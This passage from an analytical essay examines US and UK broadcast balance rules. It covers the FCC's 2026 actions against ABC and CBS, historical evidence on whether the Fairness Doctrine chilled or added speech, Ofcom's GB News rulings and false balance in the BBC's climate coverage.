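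The FCC said little about the merits at that stage. The Free Speech Center's *In legal dispute over The View, ABC argues Trump administration is trying* reports a statement in which the agency said the equal-time law "encourages more speech and empowers voters". Carr repeated that a show does not qualify for the exemption if partisan purposes drive its decisions. Since the hosts and many guests of *The View* often criticize Trump, the FCC could argue that the program favors one side. It would still have to connect that criticism to the show's choice of particular candidates as guests.

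On May 22 the bureau asked the public whether *The View* qualified, whether its decisions were based on newsworthiness or on support for particular candidates, and whether the equal-time statute was constitutional. More than 2,000 comments arrived within a week, according to Wiley's *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026). The Dallas Express found that reactions on social media were largely skeptical that the program was news. Gomez accused the agency of targeting a critic of the administration "by mob rule". ABC asked viewers for support in an on-air campaign that the FCC called "misleading", according to Bloomberg Law's *ABC Launches Ad Campaign Challenging FCC Amid License Review* (2026).

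Two press groups, the Radio Television Digital News Association and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), worried about other programs and asked the FCC to keep reading the news exemptions broadly. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that favors light regulation, went further and argued that Section 315 was probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media and not in others. Carr told reporters in late June that the FCC would "follow the facts and the law wherever they take us" (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr’s FCC ABCs*).

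The program changed its guest bookings before the agency had finished collecting comments. On July 5, the day before replies were due, the news site Semafor reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February. It stopped hosting them altogether in the months before the November election, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

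ABC's lawyers told a court that such decisions were made under duress, and by then ABC had good reason to emphasize the harm. But Semafor published its report more than six weeks before ABC sued. The election calendar also doesn't easily explain the timing, since a show that interviews newsmakers would normally want more candidates as the vote approaches. The evidence fits a chilling effect fairly well, although it does not rule out that ABC held back partly to strengthen its case. Either way, the rule did not produce the extra speech the FCC had described. *The View* could have complied by offering time to Talarico's rivals and to Republicans, but it dropped candidates instead.

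### News distortion complaints and CBS

The equal-time rule applies only to candidates. People who object to other programming can complain under the news distortion policy.

The most prominent recent complaint concerned an interview with Harris that CBS broadcast in October 2024. She had given a long answer to a question about Israel, and CBS aired one part of it on *Face the Nation* and another on *60 Minutes*. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, complained to the FCC. Trump and other critics said the network had replaced a rambling answer with a better one to help Harris before the election. CBS said it had shortened the answer for time.

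In January 2025, days before Trump took office, Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who then chaired the FCC, dismissed this complaint and two others from the same group, one about ABC's moderation of the presidential debate and one about Harris's appearance on NBC. She also dismissed a petition from liberal-leaning critics of Fox asking the agency to deny a Fox station in Philadelphia its license over false claims about the 2020 election. In all four cases, she said the FCC should not punish broadcasters for their content. The agency revived the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC within a week of Carr becoming chairman, but not the petition against the Fox station.

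Democrats have also tried to use the policy. In 2018 a group of senators, all but one of them Democrats, asked the FCC to investigate Sinclair, which owns many local stations, after its anchors read a company script about biased and false news. Ajit Pai, the Republican chairman at the time, refused on free-speech grounds.

At the FCC's request, CBS handed over its unedited footage and a transcript, and the agency published them in February 2025. They showed that both excerpts came from the same answer. The complaint looked weak, because editors routinely make such cuts and the FCC's own standard covers only deliberate distortion. But the agency kept it open while the network's parent company was waiting for a decision worth billions of dollars.

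Gomez has argued that this kind of delay is deliberate. In a May 2026 letter to Disney, published by the FCC, she doubted that the agency had seriously pursued the revived complaint against ABC and wrote that "the process is the punishment". TechFreedom's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) argues that the underlying "public interest" standard is too vague to justify even small fines, let alone the loss of a license.

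### What Paramount promised

Paramount, which owned CBS and its licensed stations, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Carr had said in November 2024 that the *60 Minutes* complaint would probably come up in the review.

Trump had separately sued CBS over the same interview. Many lawyers thought the suit was weak, but Paramount settled it for $16 million in early July 2025. In December 2024, Disney had paid the same amount, including legal fees, to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News. Later in July 2025, the FCC approved the Skydance merger by two votes to one, with Gomez dissenting.

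Skydance had made several written commitments to the agency by then:

- The new company would have an ombudsman for at least two years, who would receive and evaluate complaints of bias at CBS and report to the company's president.
- Its news and entertainment programming would include a range of political viewpoints.
- It would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

Carr welcomed the commitments. He believed the public no longer trusted the national networks to report fairly and that the changes would help restore that trust. Gomez thought the FCC had gained unprecedented control over a newsroom.

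The ombudsman would not necessarily do harm, since newspapers have employed ombudsmen voluntarily and one with real independence might catch mistakes. The job went to Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization. A successful complaint under the Fairness Doctrine usually gave the missing side some airtime on a particular issue, whereas the merger commitments brought a standing reviewer into the company without a finding that CBS had broken any rule. Because Skydance offered the commitments itself, CBS had no order that it could easily challenge in court.

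### Kimmel's suspension

In a September 2025 monologue, Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, accused Trump's supporters of trying to score political points from the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and of trying to deny that the suspect was one of them. Two days later Carr discussed the remarks on the conservative commentator Benny Johnson's podcast.

"We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said, in a recording transcribed by the free-speech group FIRE. He said the companies could act on Kimmel, or there would be more work for the FCC. He suggested that local stations refuse to run the show because they risked fines or losing their licenses if their content amounted to a pattern of news distortion.

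Within hours Nexstar, which owned many stations affiliated with ABC, announced that it would drop the program, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel returned in less than a week, though some stations kept him off for a few days more. Nexstar was trying to buy a rival, TEGNA, which required the FCC's consent. The companies applied for it two months later, according to a court filing by the FCC (2026). (By May 2026 a federal court had barred the two from further integrating their operations while it considered antitrust claims.)

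Carr denied that the government had caused the suspension and attributed it to ratings and the companies' own decisions. He had also long argued that local stations should be free to reject national programs that do not suit their communities. That position is reasonable, and a station that simply disliked Kimmel's remarks was entitled to drop him. But the decision is harder to treat as independent when the official urging it also regulates the station and has just mentioned its license. Nexstar may well have had its own reasons, and outsiders can't say how much each of them counted.

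The legal threat was weak. Applying the news distortion policy to a comedian's monologue would have stretched the policy considerably, and the FCC would still have needed evidence from outside the broadcast. Some Republicans also objected, and Senator Ted Cruz compared Carr's language to a mobster's. But Carr never had to defend his theory in court, because the companies acted before the FCC issued any order.

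### The review of ABC's licenses

The pressure on ABC became more formal in April 2026. Kimmel joked about the president and Melania Trump in another monologue, and Trump called on ABC to fire him. The next day, April 28, the FCC ordered the early license renewals and gave ABC's stations 30 days to apply.

The agency did not mention Kimmel. It had been investigating Disney, ABC's parent, for possible discrimination through its diversity programs. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* quotes the rule that allows the FCC to call for an early renewal application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". According to WABC-TV's *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* (2026), a filing by ABC's New York station, the FCC had not used this power for more than fifty years until the day before the ABC order, when it sent a similar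 order to a small broadcaster called Bridge News. The Bridge News order might suggest that the FCC was not singling out ABC, but it might equally have served to create a precedent. Because the two orders came only a day apart, the earlier one is weak evidence either way.

Disney and ABC sued the FCC on August 18. In the complaint, ABC (2026) described months of steadily increasing pressure, from Carr's podcast remarks to the license order. The FCC answered with a brief, FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), that made these main points:

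- After a year of investigation, Disney's answers about its diversity policies were still deficient, so the agency needed a stronger tool.
- The order took nothing away from the stations, which could keep broadcasting throughout the review.
- Carr had said that he was "open-minded" and had made no decision.
- Congress had assigned challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts, so a district court could not hear the case.

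The FCC also argued that an injunction "would only hobble" its investigation of the discrimination allegations, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

Outside groups filed briefs on both sides, and they did not divide simply by ideology. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) lists a brief for the FCC from the Republican campaign committees for the House and Senate. ABC had a brief from a coalition that included the libertarian Cato Institute, the writers' group PEN America and the consumer group Public Knowledge. At the hearing in October, Judge Loren AliKhan allowed both sides to write to her about the other tools the FCC could have used to get information from Disney. Those tools matter because calling in eight licenses was an indirect way to get documents,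 if documents were mainly what the agency wanted.

On November 25 AliKhan issued a preliminary order blocking the review. She wrote that Disney had in fact responded to every query in the diversity investigation. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also rejected the argument that nothing had happened to ABC yet, because a company facing the loss of its licenses might well change what it broadcasts long before the agency decides.

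ABC's lawyers had given the court examples of such changes. They cited the end of candidate interviews on *The View* and a Kimmel interview with Talarico that went to YouTube instead of the television broadcast. Talarico was by then the Democratic nominee for the Senate seat he won in November. In July, ABC decided not to show an address by Trump on its television network but streamed it on its digital news service. The lawyers said ABC would not have streamed it without pressure from the FCC. If the lawyers were right, the pressure had reduced broadcast interviews with candidates and added coverage of the president.

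Two days after the ruling, Carr said that the judge had "got the facts and the law wrong" and that the FCC had other remedies, according to DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026). He repeated his view that broadcasters, unlike newspapers and cable channels, have to serve the whole community, and that many of them have ignored that duty for years. The law does give broadcasters a public-interest duty, so his disagreement with ABC is mostly about who decides whether a joke, an interview or a debate has violated it, and whether that person may be someone the president appointed after demanding that the network lose its licenses.

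## Whether the duty to balance added or suppressed speech

In 2026 the FCC said the equal-time law encourages more speech, while the producers of *The View* stopped booking candidates. People had disagreed about the Fairness Doctrine in much the same way. Its defenders expected audiences to hear views that stations would otherwise have left out, while critics thought stations would avoid controversy, since a program on a disputed issue could oblige them to give airtime to people they had not chosen.

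In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court called the critics' prediction that the rules would reduce coverage "at best speculative", but left room to reconsider if they turned out to be right. The FCC wrote in 1974 that it had seen no credible evidence of reduced coverage. By 1985 it considered the evidence compelling. The doctrine had hardly changed in those eleven years, but the agency had new leaders and broadcasters had collected examples.

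Both predictions can be true, because a station may add a reply to one program and cancel the next. Judging the duty therefore requires knowing how often each happened and whose speech it affected.

### The cost of a controversial hour

Suppose a station can fill an hour with a discussion of a local controversy or with music. If it cares only about money, it will choose the discussion when:

extra value of the discussion > chance of a complaint × (legal costs + free reply time)

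Here is the comparison with invented numbers, assuming that a serious complaint costs $20,000 in legal fees and $1,000 in reply time:

| Situation | Expected cost | Extra value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 chance of a complaint | $210 | $300 | discussion |
| 2 in 100 chance of a complaint | $420 | $300 | music |
| 1 in 100 chance, plus a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a $10 million license | $310 | $300 | music |
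| 1 in 100 chance, at a small station with less to gain | $210 | $100 | music |

A station may expect to win every case and still play music instead of controversial programming, because it pays its lawyers either way. Even a very small risk of losing its license is enough to decide the matter. Small stations give up first, since a legal defense costs them about as much as it does a large station.

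Defending against a real complaint could cost this much. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on legal costs after a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for the city's 1974 exposition. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months, during which its manager worked 207 hours on the case. Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on private pensions. Reply time could cost far less. The station in *Red Lion* had offered to sell Fred Cook time at the rate Billy James Hargis had paid, $7.50 for 15 minutes.

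But a 1 in 100 chance of a serious complaint is far too high for an ordinary program. In 1980 the FCC asked for a broadcaster's response only 28 times, and the country had roughly 10,000 stations. If each station aired 50 controversial programs that year, the chance per program was about 1 in 18,000, and the expected cost in the example falls to a little over a dollar. A well-informed manager would ignore that. (Demands that stations settled privately were more common, but also cheaper.)

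So the critics' prediction needs a further assumption, such as that managers overestimated the risk or that some programs drew complaints much more often than others. An organized opponent could make a complaint almost certain by writing to the station and promising to file one. Under the *Cullman* ruling, a station that sold advertising to one side of an issue might well have to give free time to the other. On this reasoning, the doctrine should have deterred stations most from running issue advertising and hosts whom a campaign was monitoring, and least from airing routine news.

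### What broadcasters told the FCC

The 1985 report mattered because the FCC later based its repeal of the doctrine largely on it. Much of its evidence is testimony. The broadcasters' trade association submitted 45 examples, and other companies added their own:

- A radio station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults after work on it had begun.
- A Pennsylvania station canceled a series on the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith because it expected complaints from extremist groups and could not afford to deal with them.
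- A Houston television station interviewed a former city official about police pay, then refused to air his views on pay for firefighters and other city workers.
- The Meredith Corporation said that one of its television stations ran no editorials, because it lacked the resources to find opposing speakers every time.

Dan Rather of CBS recalled that when he worked at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, the station's journalists worried about the FCC and the newspaper's journalists did not.

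Defenders of the doctrine objected that these witnesses wanted it repealed, that some were anonymous, that others had misunderstood the rules, and that 45 examples were very few for an industry of that size. The FCC answered that a mistaken fear keeps a program off the air as well as a correct one, which seems right. It also argued that the statements were believable because they were admissions against interest, since a broadcaster who avoided controversy might be violating the duty to cover it. This second argument is weaker because the agency almost never enforced that duty, so admitting to avoiding controversy carried little risk and might help get the doctrine repealed.

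Even if every example is accurate, the list can't show whether the doctrine added or suppressed speech overall. That would require comparing the canceled programs with the replies that stations aired only because of the doctrine.

Broadcasters' groups had also mailed a survey to 8,810 commercial stations in 1982, and 43.1 percent replied. Of those, 45 percent had aired editorials but only 3.1 percent had endorsed candidates, while 35 percent said they would endorse candidates if the FCC repealed the political editorial rule. In 1998 two commissioners who wanted to keep that rule criticized the survey in *Joint Statement of Commissioner Susan Ness and Commissioner Gloria Tristani*. Among other problems, they said, its wording told stations that answering would help win them "full First Amendment rights", and stations that disliked the rule had more reason to reply.

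They also cited a study of television editorials. More than half of all television stations ran them through the 1970s. By 1998 fewer than 10 percent of network affiliates in the 50 largest markets did, although the Fairness Doctrine had been gone for eleven years. The political editorial rule was still in force, but it applied only to endorsements. Stations evidently had other reasons to keep quiet, such as tight budgets and the fear of annoying viewers. In comments that became part of the *Red Lion* record, Bedford Broadcasting Corporation and others reported that about 55 percent of television stations did not editorialize in 1965. They blamed uncertainty about the rules, but did not claim to know all the causes.

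I find it harder to dismiss the testimony of groups that wanted to keep the doctrine.

The Glass Packaging Institute, a trade association, reported that many stations refused its coalitions' advertisements on ballot measures because they did not want to give the other side free time. Other stations raised their prices to cover the free time. The National Rifle Association described similar refusals.

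The Public Media Center, which helped citizen groups use the doctrine, described the same effect from those groups' perspective. When the beverage industry advertised against a California measure on bottle deposits, supporters of the measure wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They asked for free airtime and urged stations to avoid the problem by not selling time to the industry. Fewer than a third of the stations sold it any, though the letter may not explain all the others, since some may never have had an offer from the industry. In Miami, ten stations turned down tobacco industry advertising after an anti-smoking group sent a similar warning. The cost calculation suggests that stations would drop this kind of speech first.

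### Talk radio after 1987

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, used industry data to compare radio formats before and after the doctrine's repeal. They found a clear break around 1987, when informational formats began to gain on others, and took this as evidence that the doctrine had suppressed speech.

The figures appear in a companion article, *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998). An industry yearbook listed each station's main formats, defined as any kind of programming that filled more than 20 hours a week. The two economists grouped news, talk and public affairs together as information. On AM radio, information made up 4.29 percent of formats in 1975, about 6.7 percent in 1987 and 27.60 percent in 1995. It gained less than three percentage points in the twelve years before repeal and almost 21 in the eight years after. On FM, it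 rose only from 4.64 percent in 1975 to 7.39 percent in 1995.

One rival explanation is that music was moving to FM, which sounds better. FM overtook AM in listening in 1979, and the number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. AM stations losing their music audience needed something else to broadcast, and talk does not need high fidelity. The timing suggests this is not the full explanation, because FM had been ahead for eight years when the doctrine ended, and AM stations had barely begun to switch. Still, owners may keep a declining format for years. The FM figures also show that repeal by itself did not create much talk, since the doctrine had applied to FM stations too. Hazlett and Sosa argue that repeal let AM stations exploit an advantage in talk that they already had. On that account, both causes contributed.

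The effect of satellite syndication is harder to separate from that of repeal. By the 1980s a producer could send one live program to stations across the country at low cost, and Rush Limbaugh's show went national in August 1988, a year after the doctrine ended. National talk radio existed before repeal. Larry King had hosted an overnight call-in show on a national network since 1978, though he mostly interviewed guests. Under the doctrine, every station that carried a strongly partisan host could have had to give time to the other side, so repeal may have made syndicating such hosts more profitable. National figures don't show how much each contributed, because the doctrine ended for every American station on the same day, which left no stations for comparison.

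Repeal probably contributed to the growth of talk radio, but the size of its effect is uncertain. A station's format is also only a rough measure of how much controversial material it airs, since a station that gives gardening advice all day counts as talk.

More talk did not mean more balance on each station, either. In 2007 the Center for American Progress, a liberal group, found that 91 percent of weekday talk on stations belonging to the five largest owners was conservative, according to the Pew Research Center. The historian Paul Matzko, reprinted by Econlib (2021), attributes the imbalance to public radio, which drew away left-leaning listeners and made conservative hosts the safer choice for commercial stations. The doctrine would have required a station that aired this kind of programming to air a reply as well.

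### Campaigns run from Washington

The clearest evidence of deliberate suppression concerns conservative radio in the 1960s. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko 2020) describes about a dozen right-wing broadcasters whose programs ran on a hundred or more stations. In 1963 many of them opposed the nuclear test ban treaty, which President Kennedy wanted the Senate to ratify. The White House secretly organized a citizens' committee that demanded reply time from stations airing attacks on the treaty. The *Cullman* ruling came from this campaign, after a small Alabama station offered the committee time only if the committee paid for it.

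The Democratic National Committee expanded the method for the 1964 election. It paid for staff to monitor right-wing programs and handed out a kit on how to demand airtime. Hazlett and Sosa, drawing on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, report that the effort produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Samples and Matzko instead report about 1,700 free broadcasts. If each ran 15 minutes, like Hargis's program, they would total about 425 hours, about a quarter of Hazlett and Sosa's figure.

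By either count, the campaign put a great deal of pro-Johnson speech on the air. It was also meant to reduce the number of conservative programs. Martin Firestone, a lawyer who had worked at the FCC, told the party in a confidential report that small stations carried these programs because the hosts paid cash. He predicted that many stations would drop them if the demands continued all year. Bill Ruder had hoped for the same result.

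The complaint behind *Red Lion* came out of this effort. The party had hired Cook to write about the political right and had ordered 50,000 copies of his book on Barry Goldwater in advance. Its monitors caught Hargis's attack, and its staff helped Cook file complaints. The Supreme Court apparently knew none of this when it found that the chilling effect was speculative. According to Hazlett and Sosa, most stations stopped carrying Hargis's commentary.

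Samples and Matzko say that the administration's campaign led hundreds of stations to drop conservative programs. They also describe tax audits aimed at conservative broadcasters, so fairness complaints were not the only pressure. They overstate their case when they write that the FCC enforced its stricter rules in the 1960s only against stations with conservative programs, since the 1967 cigarette ruling went against WCBS.

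President Nixon's aides cited the Kennedy precedent. During one month in 1969, Nixon told his staff 21 times to act on coverage he considered unfair. His aide Jeb Magruder thought this was too scattered, and proposed monitoring broadcasts and making official complaints through the FCC. In 1970 another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the networks and reported that they were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". Colson had a reason to report success to his superiors, and the executives' politeness in a meeting is poor evidence of what their networks broadcast.

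A change at CBS is better evidence. In 1973, after its chairman, William Paley, met Nixon's chief of staff at the White House, the network stopped airing analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Paley said he only wanted better and more balanced coverage. CBS brought the analysis back four and a half months later, after a memo about the meeting leaked.

Nixon's allies also challenged the licenses of Florida television stations owned by the *Washington Post*'s parent company. The stations faced three expensive challenges. Two dated from 1970, before Watergate, but Nixon said privately in 1972 that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing a license because of its Watergate reporting. The stations kept their licenses, and the newspaper continued its reporting.

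Supporters of the fairness doctrine argued in 1985 that officials could abuse license renewals and tax audits even without it. The FCC agreed, but saw no reason to leave officials an extra tool. There is historical support for both points. In 1941, before the doctrine existed, the FCC chairman under President Roosevelt opened hearings, at Roosevelt's request, on newspapers that owned radio stations. The agency also held up newspapers' applications for FM licenses for more than two years. Most newspapers had opposed Roosevelt's reelection.

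### Groups that won airtime

The defenders' best cases involve people who could not have afforded airtime. Public Media Center's *Talking Back* (1983), a handbook for citizen groups, covered how to gather evidence, negotiate with stations and complain to the FCC. In one campaign the center described to the FCC, an anti-nuclear group took only 48 hours to contact every radio station and learn which were running the industry's advertisements. On a Thursday night, it filed a complaint by telegram against the largest station, which settled the next day. By that night, every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the group's for free.

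Few stations would have done that voluntarily a few days before a vote. But some had said that their news programs already provided balance, and the FCC noted that the group had not disputed this. The group wanted its own advertisements on the air. In another case, stations offered a coalition opposed to nuclear dumping a place on a talk show. The coalition insisted on running advertisements it had made itself, and the stations agreed after it threatened to challenge their license renewals.

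The antismoking messages that followed the cigarette ruling are probably a stronger example of added speech, because tobacco companies were large advertisers and stations had little commercial reason to run them. Black viewers in Jackson also used the law to challenge WLBT, which had kept their views off the air, though they won through a license proceeding rather than an order for reply time.

Powerful complainants could use the doctrine too. Florida Power & Light complained about WINZ, a Miami radio station running a petition drive against an electricity rate increase. The FCC cleared the station, but its manager believed the utility had wanted the accusation to bring the station bad publicity. The mayor of Milwaukee pursued WTMJ for three years over editorials that criticized him. He lost, but the station spent more than $17,000 on legal fees.

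The duty of balance covered only "major" or "significant" viewpoints, so a group with few supporters had little claim to a reply. Justice William Brennan warned in 1973 that this favored established opinions. WXUR, for example, broadcast far more controversy than most stations and lost its license partly for handling it unfairly.

### The duty to cover and the duty to balance

There is very little evidence on whether a duty to cover controversial issues can work, because the FCC hardly tried to enforce one. The only complaint it upheld under this duty was Representative Patsy Mink's in 1976, about a West Virginia radio station that had not covered strip mining. In 1985 the FCC considered enforcing the duty more strictly to offset the chilling effect, but decided against it because officials would then have been choosing subjects for journalists.

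Some evidence comes from a separate set of guidelines on how much news, talk and public affairs stations should air. Until 1981 the FCC expected these to fill 8 percent of an AM station's schedule and 6 percent of an FM station's. Hazlett and Sosa found that dropping the guidelines had little effect on the supply of information on radio. Television may have been different. A study by Essential Information, a public-interest research group, reported in the Los Angeles Times (1989), found that commercial stations gave 51 percent less time to issue-oriented public affairs in 1988 than in 1979.

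That finding contradicts the promise that stations would cover more once the doctrine was gone. But the FCC had lifted its television guidelines in 1984, so much of the decline may have come before repeal. Aufderheide's *After the Fairness Doctrine* (1990) examined controversial programming after repeal from the standpoint of the public interest. This standpoint is useful here because a growing market for opinionated talk radio does not guarantee a local program on the school budget.

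The evidence on how the duty to balance affected speech is strongest for paid advertising about ballot measures. Groups that used the doctrine and groups that suffered from it both described stations giving free time to one side or refusing to sell time to the other. The evidence is also fairly strong for the conservative hosts whom the Democratic Party monitored in the 1960s. For everyday news and discussion, the evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from broadcasters who wanted the rule repealed, and neither the FCC nor Hazlett and Sosa counted the programs stations dropped or the replies they added.

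## Impartiality rules that stayed in force in the United Kingdom

British law still requires television and radio stations to treat news and political controversy with "due impartiality". The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes and enforces the detailed rules. Most recent disputes concern GB News, an opinion-heavy channel launched in 2021, whose presenters have included Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, and the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg. Some critics think Ofcom has let the channel become a party mouthpiece, while others think Ofcom has persecuted it. The High Court has ruled once in favour of each side.

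### What "due" allows

In its Broadcasting Code, Ofcom (2019) defines impartiality as not favoring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the program. Stations don't have to divide time equally or represent every argument. What counts as adequate depends partly on the type of program, what the audience expects and how clearly the station signals the program's content. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required an earlier regulator's rules to make clear that due impartiality does not require "absolute neutrality on every issue".

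The requirements vary with the material:

- News must be duly accurate and duly impartial. Politicians may not read or report it in news programs, except in exceptional cases.
- On political controversies and current public policy, a station may balance one program with another, as long as the two are editorially linked and reach a similar audience within an appropriate period.
- On major controversies, usually those of national importance, a station must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in each program or in "clearly linked and timely" ones.
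- Local radio only has to avoid giving some views undue prominence across its output as a whole.

A channel that shows a documentary arguing for rent control could present the other side in a studio debate a few days later, but it should normally tell viewers that the two programs are linked. The Fairness Doctrine did not require this. Knowing about the link lets viewers notice a missing reply without monitoring everything the channel airs.

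Hosts may give their own opinions if the program or series adequately represents other views, but stations have to exclude the license holder's views on political controversies. This rule is close to the ban on editorials that the FCC gave up in 1949. A British owner can still hire commentators who agree with him, as an American owner could under that ban.

### How Ofcom handles complaints

Most investigations start with audience complaints, though Ofcom can also open one itself, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Taming the Hydra* explains. Staff assess each complaint against the Code and dismiss the great majority without investigating. If Ofcom finds a serious breach, it can tell the station not to repeat the material, order an on-air correction, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the license.

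In 2025–26, Ofcom closed 65,968 complaints, which made up 8,544 cases. It completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches. The year before, it closed 72,442 complaints, completed 57 investigations and found 33 breaches. These figures cover all the broadcasting rules, including those on offensive material and advertising, so they don't measure how often impartiality complaints succeed.

Roughly one case in 600 ended in a breach finding in 2025–26, which is about as discouraging as the American record of the 1970s. But Ofcom found a breach in more than half of the investigations it completed, a much higher share than the FCC's in 1980. In Britain the first assessment matters most, and critics who think Ofcom too lenient complain about that stage.

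The number of complaints about a program is a poor guide to whether it broke the rules. Ofcom's *Weekly audience report* (2026) for one week in July lists three GB News programs with 1,218, 1,074 and 576 complaints. The next highest total was 59, for a World Cup match. Ofcom notes that the number of complaints does not indicate how serious an issue is. Such a large gap could come from offended viewers, an organized campaign or both.

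Ofcom also regulates the BBC, which is publicly funded and by far the largest news broadcaster in the country. Until 2017 the BBC Trust, a body within the corporation, made the final decision on impartiality complaints. Complainants must still normally go to the BBC first, but can go to Ofcom if they are dissatisfied with the response. Ofcom can fine the BBC but can't shut it down, because the BBC exists under a Royal Charter. After a scandal over the BBC's news editing, Ofcom said the corporation's board "must take a firmer grip", according to IBC, a trade publication. In Ofcom's figures from May 2025, 70 percent of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy.

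### Two court rulings on GB News

In March 2024 Ofcom ruled against GB News over two editions of *State of the Nation*, a current affairs program hosted by Rees-Mogg, then a member of Parliament. *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (Tettenborn, 2025) describes how he twice broke off briefly to read out urgent news or question reporters about it. Ofcom decided that this made him a newsreader in a news program.

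On February 28, 2025, the High Court quashed both decisions. It held that a program cannot legally be both a news program and a current affairs program, and that the ban on politicians applies only to news programs. A politician who reads a news flash during a current affairs show comes under the general duty to present news impartially. Ofcom (2025) chose not to reinvestigate the two programs and withdrew three other findings against GB News. It also dropped six open investigations into politicians who presented programs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

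Ofcom then proposed to stop politicians from acting as newsreaders, news interviewers or reporters in any type of program. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters* that broadcasters worried this would amount to a "de facto ban" on politicians as presenters. In October 2025, Ofcom left the rule unchanged and issued new guidance instead (Ofcom, 2025). If an MP presents news in a non-news program, Ofcom will probably consider that, along with the MP's position on the issue, when it judges impartiality. The exception that lets politicians present news in news programs now covers only circumstances that the station could not control or foresee. Politicians may still host current affairs shows unless they are candidates in a current or imminent election.

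The second case concerned *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, an hour-long live program on February 12, 2024, in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, some months before a general election. Ofcom received 547 complaints and began investigating three days after the broadcast. It found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform", since neither that program nor any linked one gave enough weight to other views. In October 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000, citing the seriousness of the breach and the channel's repeated violations. (In 2023 it had also found against GB News over a program in which two Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative finance minister about his coming budget.)

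GB News told the court it had planned the Sunak program as the first in a series with different party leaders. It said Labour had put its appearance on hold when Ofcom announced the investigation. If so, the investigation helped prevent the program that would have supplied the balance. Mrs Justice Collins Rice still dismissed the challenge on December 4, 2026, ruling that the channel should have made other arrangements. "There was no plan B," she said, as quoted in RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). The FCC had given the San Francisco radio station KKHI a similar answer in 1980.

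GB News is considering an appeal. Its chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, said in a statement reproduced in *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026) that Ofcom and the court had both accepted that the format could comply with the Code, and that it would return in 2027. The case took almost three years from broadcast to judgment, with a general election in between. By contrast, KKHI's opponents had their free airtime within three weeks, before the vote. The GB News fine went to the government and did not give viewers a chance to hear the other side questioned in the same way.

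### False balance and the BBC's climate coverage

A duty of balance can also mislead audiences if it leads broadcasters to present two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. The BBC's coverage of climate change became the standard British example of this false balance.

In 2011 the BBC Trust published the geneticist Steve Jones's review of BBC science coverage. He thought most of the coverage was good, but criticized editors for applying impartiality too rigidly and giving marginal opinions too much attention. On climate change, this meant inviting someone to dispute findings that nearly all researchers in the field accepted. The Trust responded with training for senior staff.

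The problem of false balance recurred anyway. In February 2014, Radio 4's *Today* program put Lord Lawson, a former finance minister and a critic of climate policy, opposite the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit later ruled that the program had not made clear enough that the scientific evidence did not support Lawson's views. In August 2017, Lawson falsely told *Today* that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the interviewer did not challenge him. The BBC admitted that this broke its guidelines, and in 2018 Ofcom found that the program had broken the rule on accuracy. That September, the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a climate change denier to balance a report.

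The Code had not required such guests. The word "due" already allowed editors to give a weakly supported view little or no time. Editors probably found it safer to book an opponent than to defend leaving one out, because a missing side is easier to notice and complain about than a misleading pairing. Jones's approach has its own difficulty, because someone has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. The evidence has settled that human activity is warming the planet, but how fast a country should cut its emissions and who should pay are still political questions on which the duty of balance makes sense.

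Experiments suggest that false balance affects what people believe. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read one comment from each side. This group was worse at telling a near-consensus from a real split, even though they could still see the numbers. In a 2013 experiment by Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, some people read a "balanced" article about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They were less sure that there was no link, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than people who read only the case against it. Both experiments measured reactions to short texts, so they can't show how much years of BBC interviews changed British opinion on the climate.

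### Too weak or too strict

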